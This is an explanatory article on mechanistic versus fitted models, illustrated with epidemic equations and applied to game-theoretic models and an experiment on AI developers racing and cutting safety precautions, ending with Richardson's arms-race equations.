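# Mechanistic and fitted models of AI development: how they work and how to choose between them

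## What separates a mechanistic model from a fitted one?

A mathematical model of AI development is a set of equations, sometimes run as a computer simulation, that turns data or assumptions about how companies build AI into a prediction of what will happen, or of what would happen if someone acted differently. Researchers in AI safety, who work to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm, model competition between developers, the pace of AI research (some of which AI systems now do themselves), and training, the process that gives a system its abilities and behaviour.

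Large decisions depend on these models. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, in part by slowing research, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. How much a given slowdown in research would delay superintelligence depends on how strongly AI speeds up AI research. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. His claim also concerns rates, in this case how fast safety work advances relative to capabilities.

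Competition matters when a company decides whether to stay in front. Amodei holds that a leading company can draw its rivals towards good practice. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's racing also induces the others to race, and that which effect is larger depends on how rivals respond. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei wants US law to make companies assess risks before each new training run. Such an assessment needs some prediction of what the run will produce.

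A mechanistic model has equations that state what causes what, so each part stands for a process in the world, such as one person infecting another or one company spending more because a rival has caught up. A fitted model is a curve or statistical relation chosen because it matches data, with no claim about causes. Economists call mechanistic models "structural" and fitted ones "reduced-form". Philosophers of science often call fitted models "phenomenological", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives a common definition of a phenomenological model as one that represents only the observable properties of its subject and postulates no hidden mechanism.

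### One epidemic, two models

An epidemic illustrates the difference. Ten people in a city of a million have a new infection. While nearly everyone else can still catch it, each infected person infects 0.4 others per day. Infected people recover at a rate of 0.2 per day, so the infection lasts five days on average. The number of infected people therefore grows at a rate of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 per day, which compounds to about 22% a day, and doubles every three and a half days.

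An analyst with only the daily counts can fit an exponential curve to them, such as infected people = 10 × e^(0.2t), where t is the number of days. *Mathematical models to characterize the early phase of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of New Mexico, uses this type of curve and calls it an empirical model because it describes the growth phase without explaining how the virus spreads.

The mechanistic alternative is the SIR model, which epidemiologists have used since the 1920s. It divides the population into the shares that are susceptible (S), infectious (I) and recovered (R). With β for the infection rate and γ for the recovery rate, the equations that Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, set out are:

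dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

The product SI carries the mechanism. New infections need an infectious person and a susceptible one to meet, so they become rarer as susceptible people run out. With β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2, the two models give these numbers of infected people:

| Day | Exponential curve | SIR model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 4,030 | 3,970 |
| 40 | 29,800 | 26,600 |
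| 50 | 220,000 | 112,000 |
| 58 | 1,090,000 | 152,000 |

For a month, nobody could tell the fitted curve from the SIR model, because the 1.5% gap between them is smaller than the ordinary noise in case counts. By day 50 the curve gives double the model's figure, and just before day 58 it exceeds the city's whole population. The SIR epidemic peaks at about that time, with about 15% of people infected at once. Half the city has caught the disease by then, so an infectious person meets susceptible people half as often as at the start, and new infections only just balance recoveries.

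After the peak, the outbreak declines, and some people are never infected. *Identifiability in Epidemic Models with Prior Immunity and Under-Reporting* (Bergström, Favero and Britton, 2026) gives the equation 1 − z = e^(−Rz) for the share z of initially susceptible people who eventually catch the disease. R is the reproduction number, the number of people one case infects at the start of the outbreak. It equals β/γ, which is 2 in this city, so z ≈ 0.80.

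To get that 80%, the modeller had to supply three things that the curve didn't need: the population size, the rule that people who recover cannot catch the disease again, and separate values for the two rates. The separate values are needed because the final size depends on the ratio of the rates, while early growth depends only on their difference. The mechanism also has its own assumptions, which may be false: everyone mixes with everyone else, and nobody changes their habits. If frightened people start staying at home in week six, both columns of the table are wrong.

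### The vocabulary

A parameter is a number that stays fixed while the model runs. The exponential curve has two, the starting count and the growth rate. The SIR model has the infection rate, the recovery rate, and the share of the population that starts in each group.

Modellers get such numbers by calibration or by estimation. Calibration means setting parameters so that the model reproduces chosen target values, which may be judgements. Suppose the counts grow at 0.2 per day and doctors think patients stay infectious for five days. Then the recovery rate must be 1/5 = 0.2 and the infection rate 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Dawkins, Srinivasan and Whalley (2001), in *Calibration*, similarly describe calibration in economics as a deterministic calculation of values consistent with the data. The calculation gives no measure of how far off the doctors' five days might be, and Hansen and Heckman (1996),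 in *The Empirical Foundations of Calibration*, wanted economists to report the uncertainty of their parameters routinely.

Estimation uses a statistical method to infer the parameters from data and report their uncertainty. The reported uncertainty can be misleading. Bergström and colleagues simulated an epidemic with a true growth rate of 0.333 and estimated it at 0.346, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.344 to 0.349. This narrow interval excludes the true rate. It accounts for scatter around the fitted line, but not for an outbreak that starts in an unusual way.

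A model's parameters are identifiable if the available data could single out one set of values for them. Early case counts in the city can't do this. An infection rate of 0.3 and a recovery rate of 0.1 also give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so do an infection rate of 0.8 and a recovery rate of 0.6. Yet 94% of people eventually catch the disease with the slower recovery rate, compared with only 45% with the faster one.

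The cases also differ in their counterfactuals, meaning what would happen if some action or condition were different. If the city halved all contacts, and with them the infection rate, the original epidemic would stop growing, the slow-recovery one would still grow by 5% a day, and the fast-recovery one would shrink by about 20% a day. Case and colleagues note more generally that parameter sets that fit the early data equally well still predict different responses to interventions. In their simulated outbreak, the growth rate became clear quickly, but the infection rate and the reproduction number stayed uncertain for much longer. Taking 40 measurements before the peak instead of 10 did little to reduce that uncertainty.

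Collecting more counts of the same kind therefore helps little, and the missing knowledge has to come from another source. *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* shows that the infection rate can be calculated from early growth once the recovery rate is known. *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak*, on the Omicron wave in England, notes that to calculate the reproduction number from the growth rate, epidemiologists also need the typical time between one infection and the next. Estimating that time generally requires data on individuals, often within households.

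Sometimes even perfect case counts cannot determine a model's parameters. Bergström and colleagues call this structural unidentifiability, to distinguish it from practical unidentifiability, which comes from noisy or scarce data. They prove it for an SIR model in which some cases go unreported and some people start out immune. With 40% of cases reported, 30% of people immune and an infection rate of 1.9, the model produces exactly the same curve of reported infections as with 24% reported, nobody immune and a rate of 1.14. A survey of immunity in the population would show which set of values is correct.

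Extrapolation means using a model beyond the range of the data used to build it. Predicting day 58 on day 30 is extrapolation with either model. The curve's prediction depends on growth continuing as before, and the mechanistic model's prediction depends on its equations and both rates continuing to hold. An out-of-sample test compares predictions with data not used to build the model. In a backtest, the analyst builds the model on data up to some past date and scores it on what followed. The result depends a good deal on the length of the test. With the true early growth rate, the exponential curve overshoots the SIR epidemic by only about 4% on day 35, which most people would count as a pass, but by a factor of two on day 50.

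### Two cultures and a third

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, described a related choice that divided statisticians into two cultures. Data modellers assume that a particular random process generated the data, typically a linear regression or similar model, and then check the fit. Algorithmic modellers treat the process as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts well, such as a decision tree or a neural network. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and thought that their commitment to it had led to questionable conclusions, because they were learning about the model's mechanism rather than nature's.

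Breiman proposed judging a model by its accuracy on cases it had not seen. By that standard, a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, cut the error on a letter-recognition task from 12.4% for a single tree to 3.4%, but its workings are very hard to follow. Breiman also found something close to the identifiability problem. He trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and got 32 distinct solutions, which had about the same test error but each gave a different picture of the data.

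Miller, Foti and Fox (2021), in *Breiman's two cultures*, say that data models and algorithmic models both rely on correlations rather than mechanisms. They add mechanistic models as a third group, with epidemic equations as an example. Breiman's dispute was therefore mostly between people who used different kinds of fitted models.

The statistician David Cox made the case for mechanism in a comment published with Breiman's article. He accepted, somewhat reluctantly, that a black box can be the better choice when the prediction concerns situations like those in the data, and gave short-term economic forecasting and real-time flood forecasting as likely examples. But he said that much prediction concerns quite different conditions, such as the future course of variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease, in Britain. Prediction in such cases becomes more and more tentative without some understanding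 of the underlying process. Economists have a similar worry that a change of policy can break a relation that used to fit.

### The steps in between

Few working models are purely mechanistic or purely fitted. A pure curve has time as its only input, like the exponential in the city example. A curve with causal inputs relates the outcome to things that plausibly drive it. For example, an analyst might regress the growth of cases on how much people travel and whether the schools are open. The inputs may well be causes, but the shape of the relation comes from the data. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that link an AI system's performance to its size, data and computing power, are of this type. Many "reduced-form" studies in economics are too, since they can establish that a policy had an effect without tracing how. Low and Meghir (2017), in *The Use of Structural Models in Econometrics*,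 see the main benefit of a structural model as helping researchers understand the mechanisms that determine outcomes and analyze policies that are still hypothetical.

A mechanism with fitted parameters takes its equations from theory and its numbers from data, as when an epidemiologist estimates β and γ from a whole wave of cases. A mechanism with assumed parameters has the same equations, but the modeller chooses the numbers by judgement or takes them from another setting. The two can look identical, so a reader has to check where the numbers came from.

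Many models combine mechanistic and fitted parts. Miller and colleagues built one to forecast blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes, including under insulin doses and meal times that had not occurred. Purely statistical models often made nonsensical predictions, such as a large rise in glucose after a large dose of insulin. A physiological simulator got the direction right but was too rigid for real patients, whose insulin sensitivity varies through the day and whose diet logs contain errors. So they kept the simulator's equations and used a fitted component to vary the equations' parameters over time.

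That flexibility has a drawback, as one of their COVID-19 examples shows. Some modellers added policy measures such as school closures to epidemic equations to measure what each had achieved. A later simulation study found that one prominent model of this type, although it contained a mechanism, was too flexible to separate the effects reliably.

### Explaining and predicting

*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) distinguishes explanatory modelling, which tests a causal theory, from predictive modelling, which aims to predict new observations accurately. This distinction by purpose does not match the one between mechanistic and fitted models, because social scientists mostly test causal theories by fitting ordinary regressions and rely on the theory to justify interpreting the results causally.

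The two purposes pull apart for a mathematical reason. The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of three terms:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the scatter that no model can remove. Bias is the error from having the wrong form of model, and variance is the error from estimating the model's parameters from a limited sample. Someone who wants an explanation tries to reduce bias, while a forecaster wants to reduce the total error and may accept some bias in exchange for a larger fall in variance.

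A false model can therefore predict better than the true one. Shmueli demonstrates this by dropping q predictors from a correct linear regression model. The smaller model predicts better whenever q times the noise variance exceeds the part of the dropped predictors' effect that the remaining predictors cannot account for. This tends to happen when data are noisy or scarce, when the dropped effects are small, or when the predictors are highly correlated.

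The first month of the epidemic meets several of these conditions. An official with thirty days of patchy counts who must decide how many beds to prepare for day 35 may do better with the exponential curve than with a fitted SIR model. The curve is false, but this introduces an error of only about 4% on that day, and using it avoids estimating a second rate that the data barely constrain. The curve is no use for estimating the eventual size of the outbreak.

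Shmueli treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as separate dimensions, with every model having some of each. Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, had the causes wrong but predicted well enough to serve navigators for centuries. She asks researchers to report both, whichever one they were after, and objects to the common habit of inferring predictive power from how well a model fits the data used to build it.

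## How do mechanistic models of an AI race work?

When researchers began to model a race to build very powerful AI, no such race had finished, so they had no outcomes to fit a curve to. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) started instead from assumed causes: developers differ in ability, precautions slow them down, and each would rather win than lose. From these they calculated how careful the developers would be.

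### Skill, precautions and enmity

In one model, several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own safety level. The losing teams' precautions don't affect these probabilities.

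A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The value of μ determines how much ability counts compared with risk-taking. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point. If μ is 0.1, that point outweighs any difference in ability, and if μ is 10 it rarely does.

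The authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can accept defeat and expect (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI works with probability s. Or it can cut its own safety to just under s − D, win the race and expect just under s − D. Undercutting pays when

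s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

If the leader's safety level is above D/e, the follower overtakes the leader. A lower level than D/e would only add risk, because the leader is already winning. Safety can't exceed 1, so the leader chooses min(1, D/e).

For example, if the capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If it chose 0.7, the follower could win with a safety of almost 0.4. That would give the follower an expected payoff of almost 0.4, compared with 0.35 if it let the leader win. With an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

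The overall risk is an average over all possible leads. With two teams, a lead of D has probability density 2(μ − D)/μ², so small leads are the most common. At e = 1 the chance of disaster is 1 − D for leads below 1, and zero for larger ones. For μ = 1 the expected chance of disaster is

∫₀¹ (1 − D) · 2(1 − D) dD = 2/3

and for μ = 2 it is

∫₀¹ (1 − D) · (2 − D)/2 dD = 5/12.

Risk falls when ability counts for more, because leads are typically larger. In a quarter of races with μ = 2, the leader is so far ahead that it takes every precaution. Adding teams raises the risk because the best two then tend to be closer in ability. With five teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 5/6.

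### When is it better not to know?

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know even that. They thought total ignorance was close to the situation at the time, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. For two teams at e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | μ = 1 | μ = 2 | μ = 3 |
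|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 33% | 15% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 30% |

In this model, more information can make a race more dangerous. When teams know only their own capability, a team takes large risks only if its capability is low, and it can then win only if its rival's capability is low too. As μ grows, the chance that both are low falls as 1/μ². When every team's capability is public, the danger comes from close contests, and the chance of a close contest falls more slowly, as 1/μ.

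The paper's abstract states this as a general rule, but the body gives exceptions. At e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 42% with public knowledge and 56% with private knowledge. At μ = 2, private knowledge is safer again, with a 19% chance of disaster compared with 23% for public knowledge. The authors therefore suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when enmity is low and ability matters little, and to keep it secret otherwise.

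### One changed assumption

In that model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the set-up but added luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where exp is the exponential function and m is the decisiveness of the race. A state that is 0.3 ahead wins 57% of the time at m = 1, 86% at m = 6 and 99.8% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the results of the 2013 model return.

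Emery-Xu and colleagues found that, with an enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the decisiveness of the race, m, is above about 6. Below that, publishing capabilities reduces the risk. States that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close cut corners on safety, which is attractive only if it is likely to decide the race. As m falls and luck matters more, closely matched states soon stop cutting corners, whereas states that don't know their rival's capability change their behaviour much more slowly.

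Two models that differ in one respect could therefore lead a government to opposite decisions about whether to make AI companies disclose their capabilities. Choosing between them requires a value for m, which Emery-Xu and colleagues admit is difficult to quantify. They expect m to be low when success requires a search through many ideas, and high when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one.

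Other conclusions hold in both models. More enmity means less safety, and states that know nobody's capability are at least as safe as states that know only their own. These results deserve more confidence than the one about disclosure, though the two models share many assumptions. Both assume, for example, that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, safety fell. With e = 1 and nobody's capability known, it can fall by half, because a state's precautions then do half as much for the safety of the technology it hopes to win but hold it back just as much in the race.

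*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how the price of computing power, or compute, affects safety when developers divide their compute between performance and safety. Safety is measured as the odds of avoiding a disaster. Better-performing systems are harder to make safe, so with the same compute spent on safety, a 1% gain in performance lowers safety by θ%. If performance and safety each grow with the square root of the compute spent on them, doubling all compute multiplies safety by 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). That is a 19% gain if θ = 0.5 and a 16% loss if θ = 1.5.

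When compute is more expensive, developers buy less of it for both safety and performance. If the developers are identical, this reduces the risk when θ is above 1 and increases it when θ is below 1. (In general, the threshold is the exponent for safety divided by the exponent for performance.) Jensen and colleagues took the form of these equations from experiments on how neural networks improve with compute, but they note that there is far less research on how safety improves with it. Subsidizing a single developer can also raise or lower the risk. A small subsidy may intensify the race, while a very large one puts the recipient so far ahead that it can be careful without losing its lead.

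### Strategies that spread

The developers in these models work out their best choice in advance. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead models developers who copy whatever has worked well for others. This approach, called evolutionary game theory, comes from biology, where successful types leave more offspring.

In one model, developers race in pairs over many rounds. Each round brings some income from intermediate products, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A safe developer pays a cost in each round. An unsafe one avoids this cost and works v times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a setback that wipes out its earnings. Monitors may also catch it in any round, in which case it loses that round's income. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their rival's previous move.

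After racing, a developer compares its average earnings with those of another developer and may adopt the other's strategy. The more the other earns by comparison, the more likely the developer is to switch. Occasionally, a developer tries a strategy at random. The calculation gives the long-run share of time that a population of, say, 100 developers spends on each strategy.

If the prize is close, income from the individual rounds hardly matters. A developer's average earnings per round, in units of the prize divided by the number of rounds that safe development takes, are then:

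| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | (1 − p)v | (1 − p)v/2 |

Developers do better when all are safe than when all are unsafe if 1/2 > (1 − p)v/2, which simplifies to p > 1 − 1/v. Safe development takes over a population more easily than unsafe development when the top row of the table has the larger sum, which requires p to exceed a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3v). If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast (v = 1.5), the two thresholds are p = 0.33 and p = 0.78.

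Between the boundaries, developers face a dilemma. At p = 0.6, two safe developers earn 0.5 each. A developer that turns unsafe against a safe rival earns 0.6, so others copy it, and once everyone has switched they earn only 0.3 each. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps in this zone. Above it, developers choose safety anyway, while below it, Han and colleagues argue, enforcing safety lowers welfare because the speed is worth the risk.

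That last conclusion depends on whose welfare counts. Welfare here is the average earnings of the developers. At p = 0.2, unsafe developers earn 0.6 each and safe ones 0.5, so a race in which every developer runs a 20% risk of disaster counts as the better outcome. In the main model a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it, and in an extension the racers share the damage. Counting losses to people outside the race would widen the range in which regulation helps.

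The advice also changes if the prize is far off and developers depend mainly on the income from each round. Han and colleagues set that income at 4 and the cost of safety at 1. If unsafe developers face a 50% chance of detection in each round and a 20% risk of a setback, each developer earns 1 per round when everyone is safe and 1.2 when everyone is unsafe. Safety still spreads, because a safe developer takes the whole market whenever monitors catch its unsafe rival. Han and colleagues recommend promoting risk-taking in such cases. A regulator who accepted their measure of welfare would still need to know how far away the prize was to decide whether this advice applied.

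### Racing or pacing

Real developers can also slow down, wait and respond to each other, which changes the effect of a close race. In the 2013 model, a smaller lead always means more danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets states wait to deploy a technology until they understand it better. If the states are very hostile and the one behind is fairly capable, it may gamble on a risky version to get ahead. In that case, the danger falls when the state behind catches up.

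In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and a firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutional readiness, rises at a fixed speed g below 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When it is above the threshold, both firms face the risk of a catastrophe that would permanently end their profits. The hazard is the rate per unit of time at which this catastrophe occurs if it hasn't occurred yet.

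Each firm's profit grows at a rate of α times its own speed minus β times its rival's speed, with α larger than β. "Racing" means both firms always go at full speed. "Pacing" means that when both firms are at the threshold, they move up with it at speed g, while a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up.

Slowing from full speed to g costs a firm 1 − g of capability per unit of time. If both firms slow down, each gives up profit growth of only (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's slower progress makes up part of the loss. A leader that slows down while its rival races gives up (1 − g)α. The firms weigh these losses against the hazard they avoid. If the hazard varies with the distance above the threshold, the authors convert it into an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing equally profitable. For α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the results are:

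| Effective hazard | Racing | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above 1 | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

In the middle range, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. With an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, two level firms each get 0.40 per unit of current profit if both pace, and 0.345 if both race. But if its rival will race regardless, a firm with a small lead does slightly worse by slowing down (0.340) than by racing (0.345). This range is consistent with both Amodei's view that a leader can draw its rivals towards good practice and Mowshowitz's reply that a leader's racing makes others race.

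The firms find it harder to cooperate when the danger is smaller. At a constant hazard of 0.4 they race, although the chance of catastrophe is 33% within one unit of time and approaches certainty if they continue. They race because they count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about wider losses would pace more readily. Faster safety research also makes pacing easier, since firms give up less growth by staying with the threshold. At g = 0.9, the two boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2. But if capabilities are already far above the threshold, the firms race even under the pacing strategy, because safety would take too long to catch up.

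Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose there is a delay before a firm's new models earn money, create risk and become visible to its rival. The firm can then race unseen during the delay and keep the lead it gains. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other values as before, pacing remains an equilibrium only if the delay is no longer than about 0.61 units of time. If the hazard is below the lower boundary, pacing is not an equilibrium however short the delay, and if the hazard is at or above the upper boundary, pacing is an equilibrium however long the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators, such as METR, inside the companies could shorten the delay.

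### Seeing that a rival has stopped

An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models each firm as advancing at full speed until it stops permanently. The danger comes only from developing the technology, so it ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep the profits from what they have built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit. In an example where profits depend on capability as in the pacing model, both firms stop when the hazard reaches α, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit. Beyond that point, a firm whose rival has stopped would lose more from the hazard than it would gain from progress, so it would stop too. Each firm can therefore stop knowing that the other will follow.

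The model then adds a random delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. A firm that stops first loses ground during the delay and remains exposed to the danger its rival creates. With α = 0.5, β = 0.25, a constant hazard λ of 1 and a discount rate r of 0.1, stopping together is worth 10 times current profit, racing forever is worth 1.18 times, and stopping alone, next to a rival that never notices, is worth 0.74 times. If news is slow enough, racing forever is therefore an equilibrium, even though it makes catastrophe certain and stopping together would be worth about eight times as much.

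If the detection rate is above rα/(λ − α + β), every equilibrium in the example ends with both firms stopping, though each would prefer the other to stop first. The threshold here is 1/15, which means an average detection delay of 15 units of time. That is very slow, since at a hazard of 1 the catastrophe arrives after one unit on average.

Distrust is a bigger obstacle. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival may be a type that never stops. Firms can then coordinate by stopping at the same moment, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster detection encourages a firm to go first, but it also undermines a simultaneous stop, because a firm loses less by racing on until its rival has visibly stopped. If each firm gives its rival about an 8% chance of being willing to stop, and the average detection delay is more than 2.3 units, stopping together at once and racing forever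 are both equilibria. Between about 2.3 and 0.56 units, racing forever is the only outcome. Below 0.56, detection is fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile. This reversal requires deep distrust. With these values, it disappears once a firm gives its rival more than about a 12% chance of being willing to stop.

These papers reach different conclusions about openness partly because they model different kinds of information. In the 2013 and 2023 models, teams choose once, so knowing a rival's ability affects only how hard they compete. In the 2026 models, a firm learns what its rival has done and can still respond. So a rule that revealed companies' relative strength might have a different effect from one that revealed whether they had slowed down.

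### Theory without data

Han and colleagues said they used theory because they had no easy access to data on the AI race. The effects of a technology are also hard to predict before it is extensively developed and widely adopted. A model would at least show which outcomes were possible under which conditions, and what a policy might do.

The lack of data is a good reason not to fit a curve, but it isn't evidence that a particular mechanism is right. It also leaves the parameters undetermined, so the values for enmity, decisiveness, the speed gained by skipping precautions and the hazard in the models above are all assumed. Researchers have since run a race as a laboratory experiment, and Gan has calibrated a race model.

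For the same reason, the 2/3 chance of disaster in the 2013 model is not a forecast. It holds only if every level of ability is equally likely and skipping all precautions helps a team exactly as much as moving from the lowest ability to the highest. The longest delay that still allows pacing, 0.61, is in arbitrary units of time, so it can't be read as a number of months.

The models give conditions for an outcome and show which way a change would affect it. For example, pacing is possible if the hazard exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), and faster safety research makes this condition easier to meet. The conditions also indicate what is worth measuring. A regulator considering a disclosure rule would want to know how often a developer with a small lead loses anyway, while one considering an agreement to slow down would want to know how long a company could speed up before its rivals noticed.

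## Do experiments and past races support the racing models?

The racing models depend on assumptions about how people behave when a rival is close. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed people racing for money. The experiment uses the same payoffs for each round as the earlier work, led by Han, on developers who copy successful strategies.

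### A race for money

Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after every later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

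A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers faced no such risk. The table gives each player's expected points if both stick to one choice, and how often people actually chose Unsafe from the second round on:

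| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

In the two riskier groups, players do far better if both stay safe, but each has a reason to make an occasional unsafe move. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and the race lasts nine rounds. One unsafe move against a safe rival wins the prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, so the move is worth about 99 points on average. If both players make it, neither gets ahead and both have added to their risk.

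Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their hypotheses before collecting any data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither hypothesis.

The clearest other pattern in the 2,888 decisions by 338 people was that players tended to follow their opponents. In a simple regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high after an opponent's unsafe move as after a safe one. The size of this effect depends on the method. For players whose own last move was safe, the factor was 1.9 in the main analysis but only 1.3, just short of statistical significance, in the preregistered analysis, which gave each pair its own baseline rate of unsafe play. Some of the apparent reaction may therefore come from pairs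 in which both players were taking risks anyway, although they might also have got into that habit by copying each other.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. In the simple regression, players who were further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Being behind predicts unsafe play only when the regression lets the effect depend on both players' last moves, and then mainly after rounds in which both had been safe. The p-value for that case is 0.048 or 0.113, depending on whether the regression also includes the player's first choice. For players whose own last move was unsafe, the estimates have the opposite sign. The effect of position is also hard to isolate because unsafe moves put a player ahead, so people who like taking risks tend to be in front.

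### A model fitted afterwards

To interpret these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies. Some players are always safe and some always unsafe. The others copy their opponent's last move, starting with either a safe or an unsafe one. When a player compares strategies with someone who earns more by an amount d, the probability of switching is

1 / (1 + exp(−βd)),

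where β is the strength of selection. Mutation adds occasional random changes of strategy.

At the reference setting, the selection strength β is 2 and the mutation rate is 0.02. With selection this strong, unsafe play is very common when the maximum risk is low and almost disappears when it is 90%. The most successful strategy at 90% is to start safe and then copy the rival. Against an unsafe rival, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind and loses the race, so it avoids the setback.

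Real players still chose Unsafe 56% of the time at 90%. The model came close to the data only with a β of 0.01 and a mutation rate of 0.05. A player who meets someone earning 10 points more is practically certain to copy them at the reference setting, but has only a 52.5% chance of doing so at the best fit.

Without selection, the four strategies would be equally common and players would choose Unsafe half the time, whatever the risk. The observed rates of 56% to 64% aren't far from that, so in the fitted model, noise explains most behaviour and the incentives of the race explain only a small part. Predicting a 60% rate of Unsafe choices at every risk level would miss each group's average by only about four percentage points.

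The fit shows that copying strategies are compatible with the results. It can't confirm that people used them, because the researchers chose the strategies after seeing the regressions and chose the strength of selection after seeing how often people acted unsafely.

The 10% group comes closer to a real test. The original plan had only the 60% and 90% groups. After the first results, the researchers revised their model, which then implied clearer differences at lower risk, and they recruited the 10% group to check. Its members did choose Unsafe more often. The difference in individual averages is significant, but that comparison treats the two members of a pair as independent. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that account for pairs and for players' backgrounds. Those backgrounds differed a good deal, with 69% of the 10% group South African, compared with 23% of the 60%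 group. Almost any theory would also predict that people take more risks when the risk is smaller.

These players may be an imperfect guide to how AI companies behave. They could earn at most £5 on top of a fixed £2, and a setback hurt nobody else. A company must consider its investors, regulators and reputation, and it may calculate more carefully than someone in a 20-minute game. If so, selection among companies could be much stronger than the best fit implies.

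A more basic limitation is that every participant had a rival and raced for the same prize. Without a group that worked alone or cared less about winning, the experiment can't show whether competition makes people act less safely, which is the main claim of the racing models. It gives some support to the narrower assumption that people respond to what a rival does. Players in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma experiments often respond to their rivals too, and the pacing agreements in Fudenberg and Koh's model depend on such responses.

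### Arms races

Countries have raced for much longer than AI companies, and researchers have long series of military spending to work with. The standard model comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the equations for the arms x and y of two countries:

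dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The reaction coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country responds to the other's arms. Richardson interpreted a and b as fatigue, because heavy spending exhausts a country, and g and h as grievances that lead a country to arm regardless of what its rival does.

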